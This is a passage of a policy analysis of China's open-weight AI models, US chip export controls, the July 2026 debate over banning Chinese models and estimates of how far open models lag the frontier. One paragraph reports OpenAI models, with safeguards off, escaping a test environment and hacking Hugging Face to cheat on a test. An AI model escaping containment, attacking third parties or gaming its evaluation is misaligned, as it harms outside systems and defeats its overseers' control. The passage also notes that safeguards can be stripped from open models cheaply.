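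The evidence on why Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba release their weights is second-hand. Moonshot did not respond when Krywko asked for comment on K3. Stanford HAI reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, and that many of them think wide use helps the whole field progress.

Around the Shanghai conference in July 2026, several laboratory leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. According to news reports that month, however, Beijing was considering limits on the export of advanced models. The laboratory leaders described Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models as a business decision. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that commerce seems to drive openness more than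 politics does.

They also say that Chinese customers pay for AI video but very little for chatbots and text, so the labs increasingly depend on income from abroad. That would make free weights useful as advertising, since a foreign developer can try an unfamiliar Chinese model without signing a contract or sending data to China.

DeepSeek may be a special case. Graylin and colleagues write that it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and owes its valuation partly to the expectation of state support. Liang, however, told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", in The Low Down's translation. If investors still expect the state to rescue DeepSeek, it can afford to give away more than a start-up that depends on sales.

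### Running on other people's chips

Publishing a model's weights can ease a lab's chip shortage, whatever its motives, because others can then run the model on their own chips. Chips used to serve customers cannot be used to train the next model at the same time, so a lab with a popular model must choose between serving users and doing research.

Once the weights are public, cloud companies can take over some of the serving. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told Krywko he expected the American data company Databricks to offer K3. Customers Moonshot could not have served would then get the model without using Moonshot's chips.

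Some users will report faults. Others will retrain the model for particular jobs and publish the results, which the original developer can study and copy. Other people supply the compute for all of this work. Tiezhen Wang says in AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping* that open source is a way to coordinate research as well as to distribute models. Wang used to head the Asia-Pacific work of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

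A well-known model also helps its developer hire, raise money and find paying customers. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after it released the open-weight model K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), and its two most recent funding rounds had together raised more than $1.2 billion. The free weights did not prevent this, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

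Releasing the weights does not give the laboratory more chips, however. It can buy some with new investment, if anyone will sell them, but a host that runs the model under a permissive licence keeps whatever its customers pay. Open release is therefore a good substitute for the compute needed to reach users, but it does little to help the laboratory train its next model.

It also works only if hosts can make money, and Liang's remarks about hosts conflict. In the transcript, he says that DeepSeek's prices leave outside hosts no profit, but also that he hopes they will run his models and that he will help them. At DeepSeek's prices, a host would mostly attract customers who have some reason to avoid a Chinese server. Hosts have a better opportunity when the developer runs out of capacity. Liang did not think DeepSeek was in that position, and told the investors that demand, not compute, limited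 its sales to businesses.

### Moonshot's eight days

Moonshot made K3 available two months after that meeting. Within hours, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot would release the weights on 27 July. Until then, outsiders could use K3 only through Moonshot.

On Sunday 19 July, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions and reserved its available compute for existing subscribers. Requests in the 48 hours after Kimi K3's launch had far exceeded its forecasts and nearly filled its computing cluster, according to TechNode (2026). The company wrote that K3 had received "far more love than we expected, and our GPUs [AI chips] are feeling it", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. Moonshot planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it obtained more computing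 power, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026).

Moonshot clearly lost customers because it was short of chips. The episode is weaker evidence that the shortage made Moonshot publish its weights, because the company had promised them before the rush began and had not expected so much demand. A general shortage of chips may still have influenced the plan months earlier.

The timing is also odd if Moonshot mainly wanted to use other companies' chips. Nobody else could host K3 during the eight days between the pause and the promised release, so those chips were no help when demand was highest. The delay makes more sense if Moonshot wanted to sell as much as it could before other companies could host it too. Moonshot may also have needed the time to prepare such a large release.

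Releasing K3's weights would not help every customer Moonshot had turned away. Someone who wanted a Kimi subscription has no use for the raw weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and cloud companies mostly sell model access to developers and businesses. Those consumers would have to wait or find another app built on K3.

### Two loops

Luong (2026) gives the most developed American account of the strategy in *Two Loops*, a March staff paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong argues that open release stretches scarce chips and, in the long run, may also make the most advanced ones less important.

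In the first loop, which is digital, a laboratory publishes a model, others adopt and modify it, the improvements feed into later models, and better models attract more users. Laboratories can also build on each other's work without repeating the most expensive part of training. DeepSeek used R1 to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and says the result outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. Smaller changes can spread widely too. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video-captioning tool that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had adapted from Qwen. Luong also points to young companies that became known through open models, such as MiniMax, whose shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

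The second feedback loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. Manufacturers that use a model generate data that can't be collected from the internet, and this data improves the model. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong where camera data improved AI quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year.

Small, specialised models connect the two loops. Developers can adapt them from the free models in the digital loop and use them in the physical one, where an inspection model, for example, can run on modest hardware inside the factory. Luong cites a paper by Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work in AI systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. American controls target the chips used for frontier training, so on this view even fully successful controls could leave much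 of what China gains from AI unaffected.

There is better evidence for the digital loop than for the physical one. DeepSeek, for example, avoided a great deal of training by using Alibaba's Qwen. The physical loop would strengthen Chinese AI in general only if data from the factories reached the people who build the models. But Stanford HAI lists control over one's own data among the practical attractions of open weights, and a factory that runs a downloaded model privately need not share anything with Alibaba. Luong acknowledges that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who wrote in 2025 that the country's good data was "fragmented and scattered". Beijing is trying to fix this with public data platforms and accounting rules that let companies count data as an asset. In the Guangdong example, data improved one factory's inspections,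 which doesn't yet amount to a national advantage.

The physical loop also matters more for economic rivalry than for safety. Better inspection models would help Chinese industry without making it possible any sooner for anyone to download a model that helps with a biological weapon. The digital loop could hasten the release of such a model, because it helps several laboratories approach the frontier with less compute and then publish their models.

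### Would they publish anyway?

If denying chips makes Chinese laboratories more likely to release their weights, chip controls add to the proliferation that their safety-minded supporters fear. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adopted it out of necessity, but the paper contains useful evidence.

China's government was encouraging open-source AI well before the controls. Its 2017 national AI plan promoted open platforms, and the search company Baidu launched one for self-driving cars. By the end of 2022, less than three months after the first chip rules, Chinese organisations had published 32 open models, according to data Luong uses from the research group Epoch AI. By 2025 the total had grown to 337, while the American total had grown from 213 to 622. The controls did not start the practice, though they may have accelerated it. Much of the growth could also be explained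 by other events of those years, such as the release of ChatGPT, the founding of many new AI companies or DeepSeek's success.

American companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google, have published weights even though no export ban limits their access to chips. Thinking Machines, a US start-up, did the same on 15 July 2026, according to Krywko. But the leading companies keep their best models closed. This suggests that companies behind them are more willing to publish because they have less to lose and need the attention more. Chip controls could still indirectly encourage Chinese laboratories to publish, by helping to keep them behind.

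Chinese companies under the same controls have made different choices. ByteDance keeps its model closed, as Liang remarked to his investors, and Alibaba has closed some of its own. Stanford HAI contrasts Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have less compute. If a shortage of chips encourages openness, the companies with the most compute should keep more of their models closed, and Alibaba fits that pattern. But Alibaba also has customers to protect and a cloud service to sell through, so its greater supply of compute may not be why it closed some models.

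Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. Stanford HAI attributes such moves to competition from good models that are free and come with few conditions, which make it hard for a company with closed models to attract developers. That pressure would continue even if the US lifted its chip controls.

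Public money has probably also encouraged developers to release their weights. Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. The laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody was pressing them to close their models, which doesn't rule out encouragement to open them.

Chan told Krywko that limited compute makes open release more attractive to Chinese developers but does not fully explain it, which seems about right. If so, selling Moonshot enough chips to serve all its customers would remove one reason to publish the weights of K3's successor. Moonshot would still have other reasons, because it needs to recruit, win over foreign developers and compete with rivals who give their models away.

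## Two replies to the Chinese case, tighter controls and preparation for the spread

Chinese laboratories would probably keep publishing models even if Washington sold them all the chips they wanted, so American policymakers need another way to deal with published weights, which nobody can recall. One camp wants tighter controls on what a laboratory needs to build a model. The other expects dangerous capabilities to spread anyway, and would use the delay before they do to strengthen defences and offer American models that people can download instead. Many people in Washington want both. In April 2025 a House committee was already calling for tougher export controls "while also preparing for a future where those efforts fail", in the words of CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*.

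### Control before release

The argument for tighter controls starts from a point that Chinese authors often make, that nobody can take back an open model once it is released. Chen Jing, the think-tank vice president whom Global Times interviewed, concluded from this that sanctions on open models cannot work. An American official can accept the same point and conclude that sanctions have to take effect before a model is released.

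Once a developer publishes the weights of a model that helps people break into computers, it is too late to delay the model's spread. A delay before publication is worth more than the same delay to a closed model, because it holds up every criminal group that would have downloaded the weights, as well as the developer and the state behind it.

American export rules do not cover published software and technology. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow* that, as a result, even the Biden administration's short-lived category for model weights largely excluded open-weight models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of their models once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

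Advanced chips are the closest thing to a chokepoint, a supply that few companies control and that the other side can't easily replace. The House Select Committee on China argues that China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make frontier chips in the quantity or quality it wants, which leaves it dependent on foreign cloud computing. The committee says gaps in policy and enforcement have kept Washington from making full use of that dependence. The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to close one such gap, targets the smuggling and diversion of American chips and was moving through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

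The November rule deals with rented compute indirectly, by licensing the chips that go into a data centre. BIS has tried for 15 years to explain how its rules apply to cloud computing, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let BIS regulate the remote use of controlled chips directly.

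Distillation is harder to block, because each request that a laboratory sends to an American model can look like ordinary business. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic now restricts users from editing the history of a conversation with Claude, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. The Atlantic Council doesn't want to abandon export controls, but it points out that companies can restructure to escape sanctions that list them by name. It compares the problem to spyware, whose sellers set up subsidiaries in new countries when one country restricts them. The Israeli vendor QuaDream used a foreign subsidiary in this way to reach European customers.

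American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories, and Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, thinks existing law would let Washington stop them. According to a congressional report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Forbes put these sales at about $500 million a year, though the figure is unconfirmed. Since the sellers are American, a ban would be fairly easy to enforce, but Chinese laboratories could probably get much of the same work done elsewhere.

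Washington has already tried a badly placed control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam writes that Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The department later reversed the decision, but an article in Lawfare argues that the lost trust will be hard to regain. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". The restriction gave customers a reason to leave models that come with safeguards for models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

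### The July debate over a ban

Kimi K3 prompted some Americans to consider blunter measures. Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist, wanted the government to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. He also argued on economic grounds against open-weight models in general, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. He predicted that their dominance would lead to "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that both claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

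The administration mostly talked about theft. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that two senior officials spoke out on the same night, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to the companies on it. A source whom Axios described as close to the administration said that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

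Moonshot released the weights on Monday 27 July as planned, along with tools for running the model efficiently, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026).

American industry did not broadly support a ban. Shao and Graylin (2026) report in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, circulated a letter supporting open-source models, and other chief executives rushed to sign it. Anthropic did not sign, but began to describe its main concern as safety instead of stolen intellectual property. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open-source models, since everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips. Shao and Graylin argue that a ban would hurt the United States more than China, because American companies would pay extra for abilities that everyone else could get cheaply.

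A break-in that same month gave opponents of a ban a better argument than price. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off escaped the company's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it required sending in real attack commands, and the providers could not tell a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It says it finished in hours what would usually take days, and no sensitive data left its servers.

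Uren takes this as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models. The incident shows that a safeguard can stop a defender as well as an attacker. But a provider could solve much of the problem by checking who its customers are and giving known security teams fuller access, so the incident is a stronger argument against clumsy safeguards than for leaving every model unguarded. Uren doubts the present situation can last, and expects open-weight models to be capable of the same kind of hacking soon.

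The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in a Tech Policy Press article, thinks a ban on open weights would stop legitimate American companies and researchers from using them, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". The article compares this to the argument that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. It also argues that mandatory safety reviews mean little if a model that fails can stay on the market.

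The gun comparison only partly holds. Someone has to make and sell each gun, whereas a single copy of a model can supply the world. But the largest models need hardware that most people would have to rent, and a law could bar American cloud companies from hosting a model that failed its tests. That would inconvenience careless or unskilled attackers more than a foreign intelligence service. The government might also have trouble in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether the US constitution protects weights as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway.

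By mid-October the administration had neither banned Chinese models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. Zhou describes a mixture of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American competitors. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicity based on published tests would help buyers judge for themselves, but it could also turn into the campaign of doubt that Ball recommended.

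### Beijing's AI Playbook

Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, looked into the American companies that already use Chinese models. After seven months of document requests, company briefings and classified sessions, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November. The chairmen compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

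Their first finding is that American companies use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers for customer support. DoorDash told the committees that it had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so regulators had no transaction to notice. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a Chinese model from Moonshot, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised it.

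These cases partly support the Huawei comparison. A model that another company has renamed and built into its own product is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, as the chairmen say, but it can be much easier to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from the models almost immediately in most other uses. Running the models in the United States also greatly reduces the risk that user data will be sent to China, as the committees acknowledge.

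In their second finding, the chairmen concede that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as frontier models, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance the market wants. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, according to Bot Mutiny. In their third finding, the chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation and to American training data.

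In the fourth, they describe open release as a deliberate state strategy for making other countries dependent. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described it as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Shao and Graylin see no grand strategy and attribute the practice to private companies that are short of hardware. The laboratories themselves mostly cite recruitment, reputation and sales, which fit neither account perfectly. A government can encourage what companies already want to do, and the quoted researchers show that people close to the state see the advantage.

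The chairmen's last finding is about danger, and it is the closest they come to the safety case for denial. They cite an American developer's report from September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, which they call by its older name, Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model.

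Z.ai was already on the Entity List. The listing may have slowed the company, but it didn't stop it from reaching that level or from publishing, and the same would probably be true of Moonshot. Supporters of tighter controls would reply that a listing does little when a company can rent chips abroad, which the November rule now restricts.

The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models. This strengthens the general case for keeping chips from China, but it has little to do with open release, because the military could get models directly from Chinese companies even if the companies didn't release them openly.

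The chairmen make 12 recommendations in five groups, and none of the group headings mentions chips. The first group is about building an American alternative. The others cover identifying which models are in use, sharing threat information, penalising illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. The recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", so that buyers know which models a product contains, and keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

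Most of this deals with dependence on China. A ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work may protect an agency from a model with hidden faults, but it would not stop an extortion gang from using one. For the danger in their fifth finding, the chairmen rely mainly on shared information and stronger defences, which the other camp also proposes.

### Preparing for the spread

People who favor preparing for the spread think controls can delay a capability but not contain it. Amodei guesses that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of four each year. If so, a laboratory with a quarter of the compute it needs gets there about a year late, and halving its compute again adds another six months. To hold a capability back permanently, a government would have to keep tightening its limits until they covered ordinary computers.

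Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay against relying on non-proliferation to prevent the misuse of AI. She wanted governments to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to make society more resilient. This buffer is nearly the same as preparation time.

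Mythos is an example of how a buffer can work. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says Mythos was announced in April 2026 and could find hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, as well as flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in other widely used software. Anthropic's Glasswing project and a similar one at OpenAI called Daybreak gave leading security firms and researchers access to advanced models so they could look for such bugs first. In July the developers of the Linux kernel disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren reports that AI probably found them, though nobody had confirmed it. If the developer whom the House chairmen cite is right, anyone could download a model of comparable skill by September.

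Defenders therefore had about five months to find and fix flaws. Later attackers can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the fixes. A browser company can send out an update in days, but an organisation that depends on old software may need years to replace it. Amodei's doubts about biology are more serious still, because nobody can fix weaknesses in people's immune systems in five months.

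Bank breaches in South Korea suggest that even wealthy institutions had not caught up. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks using an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The committees' chairmen call this an early warning. The breaches support their view that the models are dangerous, but also the preparation camp's demand for better defences, since no American rule can now remove that DeepSeek model from the attacker's computer.

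R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". But ease matters a great deal. Many people who would like to break into a bank lack the skill, and limiting a new method to experts for a few months would still prevent some harm. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months. Early access can give defenders somewhat more time, because they can start work before the developer releases a model to its customers.

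### American models to download

The other half of the strategy is to compete. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026), Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that the American bet on frontier models "could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative". Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour (protection from some liability) for American developers who publish weights.

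American open models could reduce dependence on China and give defenders tools they can run privately, but they would do much less to prevent misuse. Attackers will pick whichever model works best, and if that were a new American one, its release would have shortened the buffer. So this proposal makes most sense for models no more dangerous than the Chinese ones already in circulation. Training such models to refuse harmful requests would not make them safe, because users can remove the refusals as easily as they can from GLM. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could work better, since there would be less dangerous knowledge to unlock. A safe harbour would have to require something like this, or it could reward developers for taking less care.

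Truth on the Market argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping US export controls that have a high cost and fail to achieve their aims. Just Security questions whether the assumptions behind a decade of American technology policy, including assumptions about where the chokepoints are, still help much.

The most balanced assessment comes from Alvin Wang Graylin, the Asia Society fellow who co-wrote the Fortune commentary against a ban. In the report from Shanghai, written with colleagues, he says that the controls measurably hurt China and that nobody is cleanly getting around them at the frontier. People he met there put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and according to congressional projections, China will not make its own equivalent of the H200 until 2028. But Chinese laboratories have organised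 their work around the shortage, so further tightening achieves less, while it costs American companies revenue and damages trust between the two governments. He concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

That is more careful than the Fortune commentary, which calls the controls "a massive stimulus for innovation". Both views could be partly true, but a policy that makes frontier development harder still achieves some of what supporters of the controls want. The critics Graylin cites make a better point, that a Chinese laboratory that has learned to manage with fewer or weaker chips keeps that skill even if the controls are relaxed. Washington can relax a rule at any time, and the current administration has done so more than once.

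Several Chinese developers also told Graylin that denying them chips makes AI less safe, because a laboratory short of compute will test its models less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and a laboratory with more chips might use them all to train a larger model. By Graylin's own account, most of these laboratories treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, so it is doubtful that they would use spare chips for testing. But if a shortage does reduce testing before release, the problem is worse with open weights, because nobody can withdraw a faulty model later.

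### What each camp would have to show

The control camp has to show that tighter rules delay what Chinese laboratories publish, not just that they make training more expensive. The fourfold guess supports this claim, since halving a laboratory's compute would set it back about six months, roughly the whole present gap in cyber skills. But that holds only if the laboratory can't make up the loss by distillation or by borrowing from another Chinese model. The delay would also be wasted if somebody outside China published an equally capable model in the meantime, so anyone who supports chip denial on safety grounds should be uneasy about American open-weight models that advance the open frontier. The House chairmen do not have this problem, because they are mainly worried about Chinese influence.

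The preparation camp has to show that defenders can do enough in the time they get and that they gain more from open models than attackers do. The case is reasonable for software, where the Linux fixes and the Hugging Face investigation support it and the South Korean banks count against it. It is weak for biological weapons. The camp's more radical members, who want to abandon chip controls, also have to explain why the lag would not shrink once Chinese laboratories could buy any chips they wanted. If each month of lag gives defenders a month for repairs, a policy that adds even a few months has some value for this camp.

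Both camps accept part of the Chinese case. The control camp agrees with Chen that nobody can recall published weights, and its allies in Congress admit that American companies have good commercial reasons for choosing Chinese models. The preparation camp goes further and accepts that containment will eventually fail. But it regards the spread as a danger to prepare for, while Chinese officials tend to present it as a public good.

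Even Americans who see open release as a trap accept part of the argument about control. Another article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that won China telecoms markets, because a free model is useless without hardware and services that cost a lot more. But the article also quotes Malaysia's description of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", and contains little criticism of poorer countries for choosing them when they also seem the cheapest option. Anthropic's customers abroad had learned in June how quickly an American licensing order could cut off their access to a closed model.

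## Have chip controls held back the models China releases?

The argument for tighter controls depends on the rules delaying what Chinese laboratories publish, while Chinese editorial writers say the rules have already failed. Several groups measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and most of their estimates for 2025 and 2026 fall between two and eight months. So Chinese models are behind, but judging the controls also requires estimating how far behind they would be if Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they liked, which is harder to do.

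### The size of the gap

President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models from China. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 93% of one set of competition maths problems, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 56% on a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was released nearly six months before Kimi.

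CAISI (2026) used such scores to estimate a lag in months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. It borrowed a method from exam design, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI estimated the abilities that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

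DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference from CAISI's results. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but not to tests they have never seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like to show an American lead, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result.

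The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. This measure is lenient because it counts an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap represents about seven months of progress. Epoch thinks its estimates may still understate the lag, partly because developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

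Kimi K3 then widened the disagreement. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that "China has caught up in frontier AI". K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It also came first in a ranking of web-page code based on human votes. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39% while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

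In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate of its ECI score. K3 is good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. A company choosing a coding assistant may care most about that index, but the broader ECI is a better guide to whether China has caught up in general.

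*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest figures, based on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which scored at least as high. By 3 December no stronger open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

| Model or period | Lag behind the closed frontier | Measured by |
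|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 at its announcement, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 4.4 to 5.3 on the ECI | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 when its weights came out, July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
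| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |

A clear trend is hard to find. Raschka's lags get shorter, but Epoch's lenient average for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. Chinese newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. But percentage gaps shrink as all models' scores approach the maximum. Only six points separated V4 from GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond when CAISI put V4 eight months behind.

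These lags are all measured back from a new open model to the date when a closed one first did as well, whereas preparation time is measured forward from a new closed capability to the first open model that matches it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match it just before Christmas, about eight and a half months after the announcement. Moonshot may have been quicker, since K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, on Raschka's index within seven months of the announcement.

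Raschka's figures also suggest a limit to what denying China chips can currently achieve. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months more than K3.1 Pro. If Chinese laboratories had published nothing, people could still have downloaded Ergo, unless Amazon relied on Chinese work to build it.

### Better methods

One explanation for Chinese progress is that developers there have learned to get more out of each chip. For K3, Moonshot changed how the model's layers pass information to one another. In Moonshot's experiments, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a model with the new design matched a standard one while using 20% less computing power for training. With that saving, a developer can do as much training as it could with the standard design and a quarter more chips.

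Epoch AI's data suggest much larger overall savings in computation. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, and that GPT-5, released the previous August, took about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. But if Amodei is right that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, general progress would only have halved it between the two releases. The rest would have to come from unusually good Chinese methods, tuning to benchmarks, distillation, or the advantage of going second, since a laboratory that follows another already knows the goal is reachable and can skip many failed experiments.

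Chips still matter when methods become more efficient, because a laboratory with better methods can build a better model if it also has more chips. Moonshot made K3 almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that K3's practical performance may be about what one would expect from a Chinese model that large, and that it "should be a while before they can do it again".

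Efficient methods weaken chip controls meant to keep China from building dangerous models, because they reduce the number of chips needed to reach any given level of ability. A limit that keeps a laboratory from building such a model this year may not do so next year. Because Moonshot published its experiments, American laboratories can use the same method, so the US lead over China need not shrink even as dangerous models take fewer chips to build.

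### Chinese chips

American export licences would matter much less if Chinese companies could train frontier models on Chinese chips, but they are some way from that. Graylin and colleagues heard estimates in Shanghai that Huawei's Ascend chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one practitioner there called them "less than H100". Developers also spend a lot of engineering time adapting their models to Ascend chips.

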